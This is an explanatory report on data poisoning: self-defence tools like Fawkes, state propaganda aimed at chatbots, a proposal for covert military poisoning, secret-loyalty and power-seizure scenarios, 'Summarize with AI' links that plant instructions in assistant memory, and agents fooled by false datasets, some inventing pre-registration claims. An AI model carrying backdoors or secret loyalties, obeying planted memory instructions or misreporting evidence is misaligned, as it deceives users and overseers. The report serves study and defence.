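The detectors also flagged models that nobody had attacked. A model can learn a false shortcut from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and an outsider can exploit it much like a planted trigger. The report calls these shortcuts "natural Trojans" and says they make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from an attacked one. A detector can find a suspicious pattern, but it cannot show whether anyone planted it, or who did and why.

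### Who needs robust systems?

Some of the NeurIPS authors had thought about harmful uses. Huanrui Yang and colleagues wrote in their impact statement that no technique for improving robustness can be limited to applications with good effects, however one defines "good". Albert, Delano and colleagues quote them as part of the minority that did not treat robustness as good in itself. The remark is also a reply to their criticism, since a researcher who publishes a better training method cannot choose who will use it. They answer that a general-purpose technique can still favour some people over others. For example, better ways of processing large datasets mostly help whoever has large datasets.

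Ordinary people rely on robust models too. The applications named in the NeurIPS papers were usually self-driving cars or health care. A patient suffers if a doctor relies on a model trained on planted medical misinformation, and a passenger suffers if a car misreads a stop sign. Neither can inspect the system, just as the protester can't inspect the police's cameras.

This is a strong reason to keep working on defences, but it does not justify installing them everywhere. A company can protect a medical model and still refuse to harden a government's system for tracking protesters. The proposals of Albert, Penney and colleagues are weak because they rely on companies having that choice, which they lose once a method is public. In the proposals' own example, the state uses Baidu's published toolkit.

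### The data collector as adversary

Before machine-learning researchers took up poisoning widely, privacy scholars had treated the data collector as the enemy, rather than the person altering the data. *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis* (2011), by Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum, describes people who produce misleading, false or ambiguous data to confuse an "adversary", meaning whoever is collecting the data. It appeared a year before Biggio and colleagues' attack on support vector machines. Brunton and Nissenbaum call the tactic obfuscation, and they published a book about it in 2015.

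In *The Fantasy of Opting Out*, an article adapted from their book, Brunton and Nissenbaum argue that data collection is voluntary only in theory, because someone who avoids it may lose access to credit, insurance and much of social life. They recommend tools such as TrackMeNot, which sends fake queries to a search engine, and AdNauseam, which clicks on every advertisement. Using either tool counts as data poisoning if the company trains a model on the resulting data. Obfuscation doesn't have to work perfectly. They compare it to a spider filling its web with crude decoys of itself, which distract a wasp just long enough for the spider to escape.

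*Hiding in Plain Sight*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that the book overstates the need for obfuscation and understates its costs, but agrees that people with little power can use the technique. The book itself addresses the objections that obfuscation is dishonest, wastes resources, lets some people benefit at others' expense and pollutes data. In another review, *Privacy's Trust Gap*, the legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog call the result of obfuscation "at most a second-best kind of privacy". They would prefer rules and product design that make it safe to hand over data.

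### Poisoning to correct a model

Obfuscation mostly hides people from a system. In *POTs*, Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) asked how people could also correct a system that harms them. A "protective optimization technology", or POT, is a tool that people affected by a system use from outside, without the operator's cooperation. Their examples range from glasses that defeat face recognition to Uber drivers who switch off their apps together to push up fares.

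One of their case studies uses data poisoning to make a bank's model more accurate for poorer applicants. The model predicts who will repay a loan, and it wrongly refuses some people who have little money in their accounts. A group of volunteers takes out carefully chosen loans and repays them, so that the bank retrains its model on the new records. In the notation used earlier for poisoning, the group's problem is:

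choose P to minimise L(G, w\*) + λ × R(w\*), where w\* is the value of w that minimises L(T ∪ P, w)

P is the set of added loans, and T is the bank's existing data. G contains the poorer applicants whom the model wrongly refused, each labelled with the correct answer, that they would repay. R is a penalty for changing decisions about other people, and λ sets how much that penalty counts. The group minimises the loss on correct answers, so the same mathematics reduces errors.

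Kulynych and colleagues tested this on 1,000 German loan records, 800 of which served as the bank's training data. Adding ten loans, equal to 1.25 per cent of that data, led to nine fewer wrongful refusals in the target group. When unrelated customers also took out loans before the model was retrained, the improvement fell to seven. On average, wrongful refusals among everyone else did not change.

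Part of the improvement came at the bank's expense, because its model also approved more people in the target group who would not repay. This effect rose sharply with the seventh added loan. The simulation assumes that the group has the bank's training data and includes people of suitable backgrounds who can afford to repay loans. Kulynych and colleagues warn that easier credit can leave poor borrowers worse off in the long run. They also warn that, although the tools are meant for people with little knowledge or money, those with the most of both would probably win if several groups used such tools against each other.

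Others concentrated on making the techniques usable. In a short paper for a NeurIPS 2020 workshop, Sauvik Das proposed "subversive AI", which turns adversarial machine learning against automated surveillance with tools designed around their users. Das later worked with Logas, Garg and colleagues (2024) on *The Subversive AI Acceptance Scale (SAIA-8)*, a set of eight questions that measure whether people find a protective image filter acceptable. They refined the questions with 245 participants. Acceptance matters because people won't use a filter if they dislike how it makes their photographs look.

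### Fawkes and face recognition

The clearest case of poisoning as self-defence from this period is Fawkes, a program that cloaks photographs of faces. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020, *Fawkes*) developed it at the University of Chicago to protect people from companies such as Clearview AI. They use the field's usual terms but put them in quotation marks, calling the users "attackers" and the trackers who build face-recognition models without permission "targets".

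Face-recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers, its features, and compares faces by how far apart those lists are. Let x be a user's photograph, t a photograph of a different-looking person, and F the program that computes the features. Fawkes then solves this problem:

choose d to minimise the distance between F(x + d) and F(t), while the visible size of d stays below a limit

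The change d is the cloak. A person looking at x + d still sees the user, but the features a model extracts from it resemble those of the other person. The user posts the cloaked photographs under their own name, and a tracker trains a model on them. The model learns to connect the name with the wrong features. When a street camera later takes an ordinary picture of the user, its features don't match the ones the model learned for that name, and the model identifies the user as somebody else. This is a clean-label attack because the user labels the photographs correctly.

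In tests in 2020, Fawkes prevented recognition more than 95 per cent of the time, and every time against commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. When half of the tracker's photographs of a user were uncloaked, protection stayed above 80 per cent, but only with an additional decoy identity. Against a model that the researchers had hardened, protection fell to 64 per cent, although a more visible cloak could restore it. Robustness research weakened a privacy tool in this experiment, as Albert, Penney and colleagues had feared.

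Users cannot cloak the photographs of them that friends, employers and newspapers post. A tracker can also keep cloaked pictures until someone finds a way round the cloaking, and the user cannot improve the copies the tracker already has. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that their protection is not future-proof and that criminals could use it too. People who build harmful systems can likewise make them robust.

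Fawkes also complicates the argument about funding, because people can use it to deceive machine learning, yet a military programme to prevent such deception helped to pay for it. Its developers thank the US National Science Foundation and that programme, DARPA's GARD, whose announcement had led Albert, Penney and colleagues to ask who the deceivers were.

The artist Adam Harvey's project CV Dazzle (2010) used make-up and hairstyles to defeat an older face-detection method. Harvey later came to doubt individual resistance, arguing in HOLO's *Resistance Can Only Happen at a Collective Level, Adam Harvey Says* (2021) that attacks mostly help developers strengthen their neural networks and that only collective resistance can succeed.

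### Has the field changed since 2021?

Agnew, McKee and colleagues (2023), most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed studying "technologies of resistance" as a way to understand ethical AI, aiming to restore control to people subject to data collection and automated decisions. But *Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025) still maintained that mainstream machine-learning research pays limited attention to methods that help the public resist.

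One paper from a company and one general complaint are not enough to establish a trend. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2021 count on later papers, so any shift in the research literature remains unmeasured.

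## How is data poisoning described as a weapon between states?

In writing for defence and intelligence readers, the attacker is usually a foreign state. One of the fullest statements of this view is *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a think tank in Tel Aviv. The memorandum is part of a project on foreign influence supported by Israel's National Cyber Directorate and MAFAT, the defence ministry's research directorate.

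### An attack without a break-in

Hershkovitz compares data poisoning with hacking and propaganda. A hacker needs access to a protected system, and a propagandist needs people to read and believe the material, but someone who poisons data only has to leave false material where developers will collect it. An official who later asks an AI system for a summary never sees the original page, so cannot judge whether to trust it. Cross-checking may not help either, because human analysts and their AI tools both rely on sources such as Wikipedia.

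Well before a crisis, a state could also plant a backdoor that might do nothing until the crisis begins, and the defenders would not know whether their models had been poisoned. Hershkovitz advises agencies to assume that some poisoning will succeed, to record where their data came from, and to rehearse making decisions when AI output is plausible but unreliable.

The memorandum lists states first among possible attackers, followed by proxies and contractors, insiders, rival companies, criminals, suppliers of data and models, "hacktivists", and hobbyists with few resources. It includes artists among the hacktivists. Hershkovitz mentions Nightshade, a tool that alters images so that image generators learn false associations from them, and describes artists' use of it as defensive, both a protest and a way of protecting intellectual property. The executive summary has a shorter list of attackers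 that leaves out artists and activists. It recommends that governments treat public datasets as part of the "national security attack surface", which would include any altered drawings in them.

The memorandum presents four cases as real-world incidents, but two are experiments. One is the work of Carlini and colleagues on Wikipedia snapshots and image datasets. The other is a 2018 study of a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Researchers added poisoned records that changed the recommended dose for three-quarters of patients, by 93 per cent on average, but no patient received those doses. The third case is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which ordinary Twitter users corrupted. Only the fourth, the Russian-linked Pravda network, is a state operation. Hershkovitz warns in the introduction that strategists often describe AI in terms that engineers would not recognise, and the memorandum's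 choice of cases has a somewhat similar fault.

### Poisoning another army's AI

Some security writers want their own countries to use data poisoning. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues that the United States should secretly poison the military AI of adversaries such as China and Russia. An enemy drone trained on corrupted images might fail to recognise American vehicles.

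Conti's legal argument starts from Title 50 of the US Code, which defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the United States acknowledging its role. The president must approve such an operation in a formal finding, and Congress must be notified. Conti argues that poisoning fits this definition and could take place in peacetime, as preparation for a possible conflict. An intelligence agency would lead, with the Defense Department supplying technical help, much as agencies worked together on the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound.

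In Conti's view the law of armed conflict does not bind such an operation in peacetime, but planners should follow three of its principles anyway:

- **Distinction:** they should poison only systems with a military purpose, such as reconnaissance or targeting.
- **Proportionality:** they should design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations, to avoid excessive harm to civilians.
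- **Necessity:** they should expect a concrete military advantage.

Conti admits that poisoning could make a misidentification more likely but could not guarantee one. This is a problem for the second principle, because a targeting system that makes more mistakes may spare an American vehicle or fire on a civilian one, and whoever poisoned it does not choose which. A narrow trigger would reduce the danger, but Conti also recommends slow, cumulative distortion because it is harder to detect, and this method has no trigger to limit its effects.

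The article raises several other objections. China and Russia are improving their checks on training data. They could retaliate, and the US military is exposed because it uses open, commercial and foreign data. If a corrupted system killed civilians, its owner could blame the United States. Poisoning might also erode trust in AI everywhere. Conti accepts this last risk, arguing that national security and the safety of American troops justify it if the operation is lawful and well supervised.

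Conti thinks the surest method, though also the riskiest, is to recruit an engineer inside the adversary's AI programme. Hershkovitz's claim that poisoning needs no break-in holds for models that learn from the open web, but poisoning a well-guarded military system may require inside access. Hershkovitz also cites Conti's article among the sources for a passage on how states use poisoning, although Conti proposes an operation rather than documenting one.

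### Guidance for defenders

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance, *AI Data Security*. It covers weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, in which the data a system receives gradually stops resembling the data it was trained on. The agencies recommend recording where data came from and using hashes and digital signatures to detect later changes. These checks work the same way whoever made the change, but they miss a drawing that an artist cloaked (subtly altered to mislead AI models) before first posting it.

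Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose that US intelligence agencies test AI companies' security by attacking it, that NIST write voluntary standards for protecting models throughout development, and that the Department of Homeland Security set up a centre where developers and security agencies share warnings. They also want new government research programmes on detecting compromised models. Their concern is secret changes to American models. US agencies separately accuse Chinese companies of copying those models through distillation.

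### The Pravda network

Security writers cite the Pravda network more often than any other case. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024 as a coordinated system of more than 190 websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda across Europe. Axios reported in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) that the sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. This tactic became known as "LLM grooming".

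The following month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published the audit *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). It reported that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33 per cent of the time. The chatbots debunked the claims in 48.2 per cent of answers, and 18.2 per cent were inconclusive, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. As evidence of intent, the audit quoted John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. Dougan had told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

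Academic researchers then found a much lower rate. In April 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025). Only 21 of the 416 answers (5 per cent) supported a false claim. Pravda links appeared in 34 answers (8 per cent), nearly all from Copilot. Only four of those answers used the links to support a false claim, but about a third of the other 30 presented Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

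Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids, topics on which few reliable sources exist. They argue that if grooming had worked broadly, Pravda sites should turn up in answers to all kinds of questions. But of the 34 answers with links, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's very specific questions and 20 were responses to similar questions that the researchers had written to match Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers' questions about widely debunked claims produced no Pravda links.

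They also criticise NewsGuard's method. The company did not publish its full list of questions or its scoring rules, and it chose obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. They say it also failed to distinguish answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as false. That is hard to reconcile with NewsGuard's separate figure for debunking, but outsiders cannot check without the scoring rules.

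The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between 33 and 5 per cent. An article on Riddle, a website about Russia, argues that the two audits are compatible because propaganda does best on obscure topics. A data void can also be the product of manipulation, since a network that invents a story about an obscure village creates the void and fills it at the same time. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create voids artificially, but their results are evidence against the idea that the network has broadly changed chatbots' answers. They add that the people running Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, which is a reason to discount Dougan's boast.

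### Retrieval or training?

A link in an answer shows that the chatbot found the page while searching the web, not that the model learned anything from it in training. Sadeghi and Blachez themselves describe the network as infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", and neither audit examined a training dataset. The audits therefore mostly measured the planting of false documents for retrieval, which falls outside the definition of data poisoning.

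Hershkovitz's memorandum is inconsistent about whether the network has already poisoned training data. The executive summary says that material from the network "may later be scraped" into training data or retrieved, while the case study says that the operation "successfully poisons AI training data". As evidence, the case study cites investigators who found more than 1,900 links to the network across 44 language editions of Wikipedia, about half of them in Russian, and found that editors had changed some articles to suit the Kremlin. The altered articles could well enter a training set, but a link alone would add very little, because the linked text is on another website. Hershkovitz does not show that training on these edits changed any model's answers. Both audits also contradict the case study's claim that the chatbots gave no warnings about the network's content.

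Later tests confirm that retrieval is vulnerable. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) created 56 data voids, published one web page for each, and asked three chatbots about them. The planted page appeared in 31 per cent of the answers, and in 42 per cent when its website was reasonably visible to search engines. Only about a quarter of the answers that used the page's content carried a warning. One page per topic was often enough, so a propagandist might need far fewer than 3.6 million articles and would not need a state's resources. The researchers assumed, however, that someone had already persuaded the user to ask about the planted topic.

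Audits that focus on data voids naturally report higher rates. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a study for the Global Disinformation Index, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers about contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. Both models repeated the claims in about 70 per cent of their answers, sometimes with a caution added. Claude presented a claim as true in about 20 per cent of all its answers, and Mistral did so in 34 per cent.

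GDI asked the same Mistral model eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Some of the answers were yes, and one was that there was no evidence. GDI also gave Claude a list of 191 websites to exclude. Sites on the list had appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers before the change, and for only one after it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claims did not clearly change, perhaps because other sites had copied them.

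The British think tank Demos audited 3,000 answers from five models. According to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), about one answer in six supported claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian outlet under EU sanctions, while 52 per cent refuted them. Demos calls the technique "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers using documents it retrieves. None of these audits estimates how often people ask such questions.

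Evidence about training is more indirect. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) looked for state media pages in FineWeb, a large open collection of web text for training language models. In English, such pages made up only 0.2 to 0.6 per cent of each crawl. Russia supplied 8.3 million of them, more than any country except the United States. The share was much higher in some languages with little text online, reaching 7.8 per cent in Belarusian and 17.8 per cent in Uyghur.

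Among the English state-media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Much of the increase in later years came from publishers blocking crawlers. The number of pages from editorially independent broadcasters fell to a fraction of its earlier level, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. Publishers who withhold their work from AI developers may therefore increase propaganda's share of what remains.

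Li and colleagues cite experiments by Waight and colleagues (2026) in which a model became more favourable to the Chinese government after continued pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media. But governments mostly publish state media for human readers. It counts as data poisoning only if someone publishes it to change a model, and its presence in a dataset does not show why it was published.

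A model's answers are not a reliable sign of poisoning either. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared four open models fine-tuned differently from the same base model. The one adapted for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least when questioned in Russian, and the one adapted for Russian users rejected it most strongly. An auditor who assumed that pro-Kremlin answers came from pro-Kremlin tampering would have wrongly suspected the model adapted for Ukrainian users.

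Some developers take precautions anyway. The *TildeOpen* team removed websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from its training data. It also filtered Russian-language text on certain topics because censorship in Russia suppresses other views.

### Written plans to influence chatbots

Leaked files provide the clearest evidence that a state-backed group wants to influence AI models. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) examines 73 files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under US, British and EU sanctions for its part in Kremlin-directed disinformation. The files describe networks of imitation encyclopaedias, news sites and invented think tanks. According to a planning document from January 2026, a project aimed at Germany had created 200,000 web pages. Its monthly targets were to edit 100 articles and "train"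 six AI platforms with them.

The leak is better evidence of intentions than of results. European officials and researchers thought the files were genuine. Baker and Bengani wrote the report for Bloomberg, which used internet address records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the files existed. Bloomberg also found three copies of Wikipedia aimed at Armenia. Their hosting company suspended them in June 2026. The plans do not make clear whether "training" an AI platform meant getting pages into a training dataset or getting chatbots to retrieve them, and the report gives no measurements of any model. Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, told Bloomberg that models in smaller languages may be at greater risk because companies employ fewer people who can recognise manipulative sources in those languages.

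Ukrainian officials describe data poisoning in military terms. Mukhina (2026), in *How one invented claim becomes a chatbot’s confident answer in cognitive warfare*, reports that the commander of Ukraine's drone forces warned that Russia floods chatbots with millions of fake articles so that the chatbots repeat Kremlin narratives as fact.

### Secret loyalties

A more distant worry is that somebody could make a model covertly serve one actor. Banerjee and Aarne call this a secret loyalty and place it at the top of a scale of attacks. The mildest attack is a general political bias, such as sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party, which evaluators can find by asking about politics repeatedly. A backdoor is harder to find. Their hypothetical example is a military drone that works normally until it detects a certain marking on the battlefield, then refuses to fire. A secretly loyal model would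 need no trigger and would covertly advance that actor's interests in any situation.

Only part of this scale has been demonstrated. Researchers have planted backdoors in many experiments, including the 250-document study. Banerjee and Aarne overstate that study when they take it to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size. They also cite a case outside the laboratory, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, acting alone, put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safety restrictions. Secret loyalties remain a projection, because Banerjee and Aarne judged in 2026 that models still lacked the intelligence and situational awareness to scheme on someone's behalf. They also doubt that poisoning public web data could produce such precise behaviour,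 since the attacker cannot control what survives filtering.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, describes three ways secret loyalties in AI systems could lead to a seizure of power. In the first, AI systems have taken over most of the work of building new AI systems, and a secretly loyal model tampers with its successors until every advanced system the company builds serves the same person or group. In the second, the loyalty appears only after a model receives a password, which an insider hides in the company's code and models pass to one another. In the third, the password only switches off a model's safeguards, and the insider uses that model to plant a loyalty in later ones.

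The note's author thinks these attacks could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research, and that audits in January 2026 would probably have caught a secret loyalty. The author proposes starting experiments early so that defences are developed before they are needed. One team would poison a model and another would try to detect it, and each would improve its methods in response to the other. The best protection would combine a tamper-proof record of all training data, audits, and safeguards against anyone replacing the finished model. The author suspects that leading companies had only the audits. If so, an attacker would probably find it easier to replace the model than to poison the data.

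Besides states, Forethought considers company employees and misaligned AI systems as possible attackers, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that a chief executive could make a model loyal to themselves. Banerjee and Aarne still consider states the most likely attackers, because of their resources and their record of sabotage. They don't list protesters among the main threats, and they leave out ordinary criminals, who can make money more easily in other ways. Hershkovitz, however, thinks criminals already sell poisoning as a service.

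### Operations and scenarios

Banerjee and Aarne open with a hypothetical scenario set in 2028. Chinese intelligence officers break into an American AI company, learn how its data filters work, and fill public repositories with poisoned code designed to pass them. The company's next coding agent writes subtly faulty software whenever it detects an American customer. Nine months later, nobody can tell which new American code is safe. Each step in the scenario has some basis in research or past espionage.

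Hershkovitz blurs this line more often. The memorandum states that several attacks on public model repositories have been traced to contractors working somewhere between business and the state, but the passage identifies none of them. Its two named examples of states using hired help are NotPetya, a destructive Russian cyberattack, and Wikipedia editing by networks linked to the Chinese Communist Party. NotPetya was not data poisoning, and the Wikipedia editing would count only if the editors had meant to influence models.

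The documented operations are Russian. They involve publishing false stories in bulk, with written plans to reach AI systems, and chatbots have retrieved some of that material. None of these authors names a case in which a state planted a backdoor in another country's model. The US intelligence programme TrojAI also found no hidden triggers in use outside research, according to its final report.

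## How is data poisoning described as a commercial threat, and when do companies use it themselves?

Companies that build or buy AI systems usually describe data poisoning as a supply-chain risk. Their models depend on data from many outside sources, and a rival, an insider or a supplier could tamper with it. Some companies also manipulate AI systems to win customers or to stop competitors from copying their models.

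### A risk in the supply chain

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten most serious risks in applications built on large language models. The 2025 edition's entry on poisoning, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, describes a scenario in which "a malicious actor or competitor" writes false documents for a model to train on, and the model's answers then reflect them. In another scenario, a backdoor lets an attacker get past a login, extract data or run hidden commands.

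MITRE's *Data*, an entry in its catalogue of attacks, identifies two weak points: the large public datasets that many projects rely on and the outside firms that companies hire to label private data. A retailer might, for example, pay a contractor to sort customer messages into complaints and enquiries. Anyone who can change the contractor's labels can change what the retailer's model learns without accessing the retailer's computers. MITRE also lists tampering by someone who has gained access to the training process, and manipulation of the feedback a company collects from its users.

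The 2026 edition still lists poisoning as a separate entry. HackerDNA, a company that sells security training, says in its summary, *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, that security teams cannot patch a poisoned model the way they patch faulty software. That makes prevention worth paying for, and most of OWASP's 2025 advice is about prevention, such as recording where data came from, vetting vendors, and keeping old versions of datasets so that changes can be detected. OWASP also suggests storing information from users in a separate database that the model consults, which is easier to correct than the model itself.

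OWASP uses "poisoning" more broadly than this report does. It includes tampering with material that a system retrieves, and its examples include accidents, such as users unknowingly giving a system confidential information that later appears in its answers. This is reasonable for a company, which has to repair the damage whoever caused it, but the entry's ranking therefore reflects more than deliberate changes to training data.

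### How often does it happen?

Poisoning fell from fourth place in the 2025 list to fifth in the 2026 one, the first edition to use incident data. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs, a software-security company, that the project had gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for automated classifiers to sort them by type of risk. The incidents counted for a quarter of each final ranking, and a vote among practitioners for the rest.

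These totals do not show how many of the incidents involved poisoning. Because of the weighting, fifth place mainly reflects how worried practitioners are. Votes and incident records can differ widely. Prompt injection came first for the third time, although it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Misinformation, which covers false answers that a model may give without any attacker, rose from ninth place to seventh. Few voters ranked it highly, but it was common in the incident records.

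OWASP attributes the low number of prompt injections to companies working hard to block them, so that few successful attacks reach a public database. That may be true, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare, and only a record of blocked attempts could show which explanation is right. The count for poisoning is even harder to interpret, because a company that never discovers a backdoor in its model cannot report it.

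MITRE grades training-data poisoning as "Realized", the highest of its three grades, which means that someone has used the technique in a real incident. The grade does not depend on how often this has happened or who did it. One of the cases in MITRE's catalogue is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which did not involve a business rival.

Many descriptions of the threat come from companies that sell protection against it. *Data poisoning*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, calls the threat "no longer theoretical" and gives two examples. The first is malware that researchers found in May 2026 in a popular repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Such malware attacks the computer of whoever runs it and need not change any training data. The second is an experiment, the medical-misinformation study by Alber and colleagues.

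The OWASP list also has commercial ties. When OWASP (2026) promoted the new edition in September, it announced four new sponsors (F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo) and an expanded directory of AI security products. Wilson is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, another security company. Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security software, said it had contributed to the list.

None of this proves that the ranking is inflated. People who defend systems for a living are also the most likely to know what goes wrong. The four sponsors joined about a month after the list came out. If vendors wanted to exaggerate poisoning in particular, they failed, since it dropped a place. Excessive agency, which rose to third, concerns AI agents with more access or freedom than they need. Vendors sell products for that too, and several quoted in the announcement spoke about agents.

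### A hot-dog champion and other marketing

The best-documented commercial manipulation of AI systems comes from ordinary marketing. Companies have long adjusted their websites to rank higher in search results, and some now try to influence what chatbots recommend.

A technology journalist showed in February 2026 how little effort data poisoning can take. Schneier (2026) quotes the journalist's account in *Poisoning AI Training Data*. The journalist spent 20 minutes writing a page titled "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs" for a personal website. The page based its ranking on an invented championship in South Dakota and put the journalist first, ahead of some invented reporters and some real ones who had agreed to appear.

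Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI answers at the top of Google's search results were repeating the ranking. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. Some of the chatbots' answers included a remark that the page might be a joke, so the journalist added a line to say it was not satire. For a while afterwards, the chatbots seemed to treat the page more seriously.

Schneier's title refers to training data, but the speed of the result suggests that the chatbot found the page through search. Developers do not normally retrain a chatbot within a day of a new page appearing, whereas search software can find the page almost at once. The journalist had also picked a data void, a subject that no other source covered. The account does not include the number of questions asked, so it cannot show how reliably the trick works. Guerra and colleagues' larger test of planted pages is better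 evidence for that. A small business could copy the hot-dog page by publishing a list of the best suppliers in some narrow trade, with itself at the top, and waiting for a customer to ask a chatbot.

Microsoft (2026) found companies using a more direct method, which it calls AI recommendation poisoning. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that links to a chatbot, and the link's address contains a ready-written request. On some sites the request combines an instruction to write a summary with a second instruction, such as to remember the site as a trusted source for future conversations. A visitor who clicks sees a helpful summary. If the assistant has a memory feature, which saves facts about a user between conversations, it may also save the second instruction as though it were the user's own preference. Weeks later, when the user asks for advice on what to buy, the assistant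 may favour that company.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers looked through links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in industries including finance, health and legal services. The most aggressive ones tried to put whole advertisements into the assistant's memory. One came from a security vendor. The researchers traced the trend to free tools that promoters advertise as a "growth hack" for appearing in AI answers, including a software package called CiteMET.

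Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they worked. It reports that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The worst consequences in its article are hypothetical, such as a business that fails after its owner follows biased advice about cryptocurrency. Microsoft also has a product to promote, and the article includes search queries for customers of its Defender security software. But its examples of the requests are specific, and anyone can check a suspicious button by looking at where its link leads.

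OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, overstates the number of companies. Its AI-generated summary gives the number as more than 50, which seems to be the number of requests.

These requests change what an assistant remembers about one user, not its training data or the model's parameters, and the user can undo the damage by deleting the saved memory. Microsoft classifies the technique under headings from MITRE's catalogue of attacks, yet stresses that every case involved "real companies, not hackers or scammers". A legitimate business can evidently also be an attacker, although attackers are usually pictured as criminal outsiders.

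### False data for AI researchers

Companies have a stronger motive to manipulate AI systems when the systems' answers could affect regulation or lawsuits. In the late 1960s, the tobacco company Brown & Williamson set out to create doubt about whether smoking causes cancer. Companies that used this strategy paid for research, had professional writers draft papers and recruited academics to sign them. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) asked whether a company could now get the same result much more cheaply by leaving a false dataset where other people's AI research agents would find it.

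The researchers took real datasets on five subjects: immigration and birth rates in Europe, discrimination in hiring, police stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia, the safety of self-driving cars, and the effect of AI use on people's motivation. For each, they made one false version that contradicted the finding the real data supported and another that exaggerated it. They changed or added data, wrote misleading descriptions to match, and uploaded the files to data-sharing sites such as GitHub and Kaggle. To avoid misleading anyone outside the experiment, they kept the files private and altered the sites' replies so that the files appeared public to the AI agents.

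Three agents (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI) then researched the subjects. Their instructions did not mention any dataset. There were 450 runs, covering three agents, five subjects, two false versions and three wordings of the instructions, with five repetitions of each combination.

The agents retrieved the false dataset in 84 per cent of runs. The final report presented the false finding without warning in 49.6 per cent of runs, and the agents flagged the manipulation in only 6 per cent. Gemini was fooled most often, in 62 per cent of its runs, compared with 55 per cent for Claude and 31 per cent for Codex. Contradicting the real finding worked about as well as exaggerating it, which suggests that a company could choose the conclusion it wanted.

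Some agents made the false data look better than its makers had. They described one dataset as coming from a pre-registered study, meaning one whose methods were fixed in advance, though the dataset's description contained no such claim. Other agents found both the real and false versions and questioned the methods behind the real one. Longer instructions that called for critical analysis led to fewer false conclusions, but the agents did not get better at spotting the manipulation. Gyevnár and colleagues think the wording mainly changed which datasets the agents retrieved.

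Gyevnár and colleagues tested two remedies in a second set of 450 runs. When they told the agent to act as a rigorous and honest scientist, 17 per cent of runs still ended in a false conclusion. The other remedy added an audit of each dataset, in which the agent looked for papers that cited the data, checked signs of its reputation such as downloads, searched for statistical oddities and compared it with related datasets. They also warned the agent that the data might be poisoned. With the audit, the attacker never fully succeeded, and the agents detected the manipulation in 77 per cent of runs.

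The audit's perfect result may not hold outside the experiment, where the researchers used only low-effort methods of falsification. The most useful warning signs were disagreement with other datasets and crude anomalies, such as impossible values. A company that knew about the audit could make its numbers more plausible, or publish several false datasets that agree with one another.

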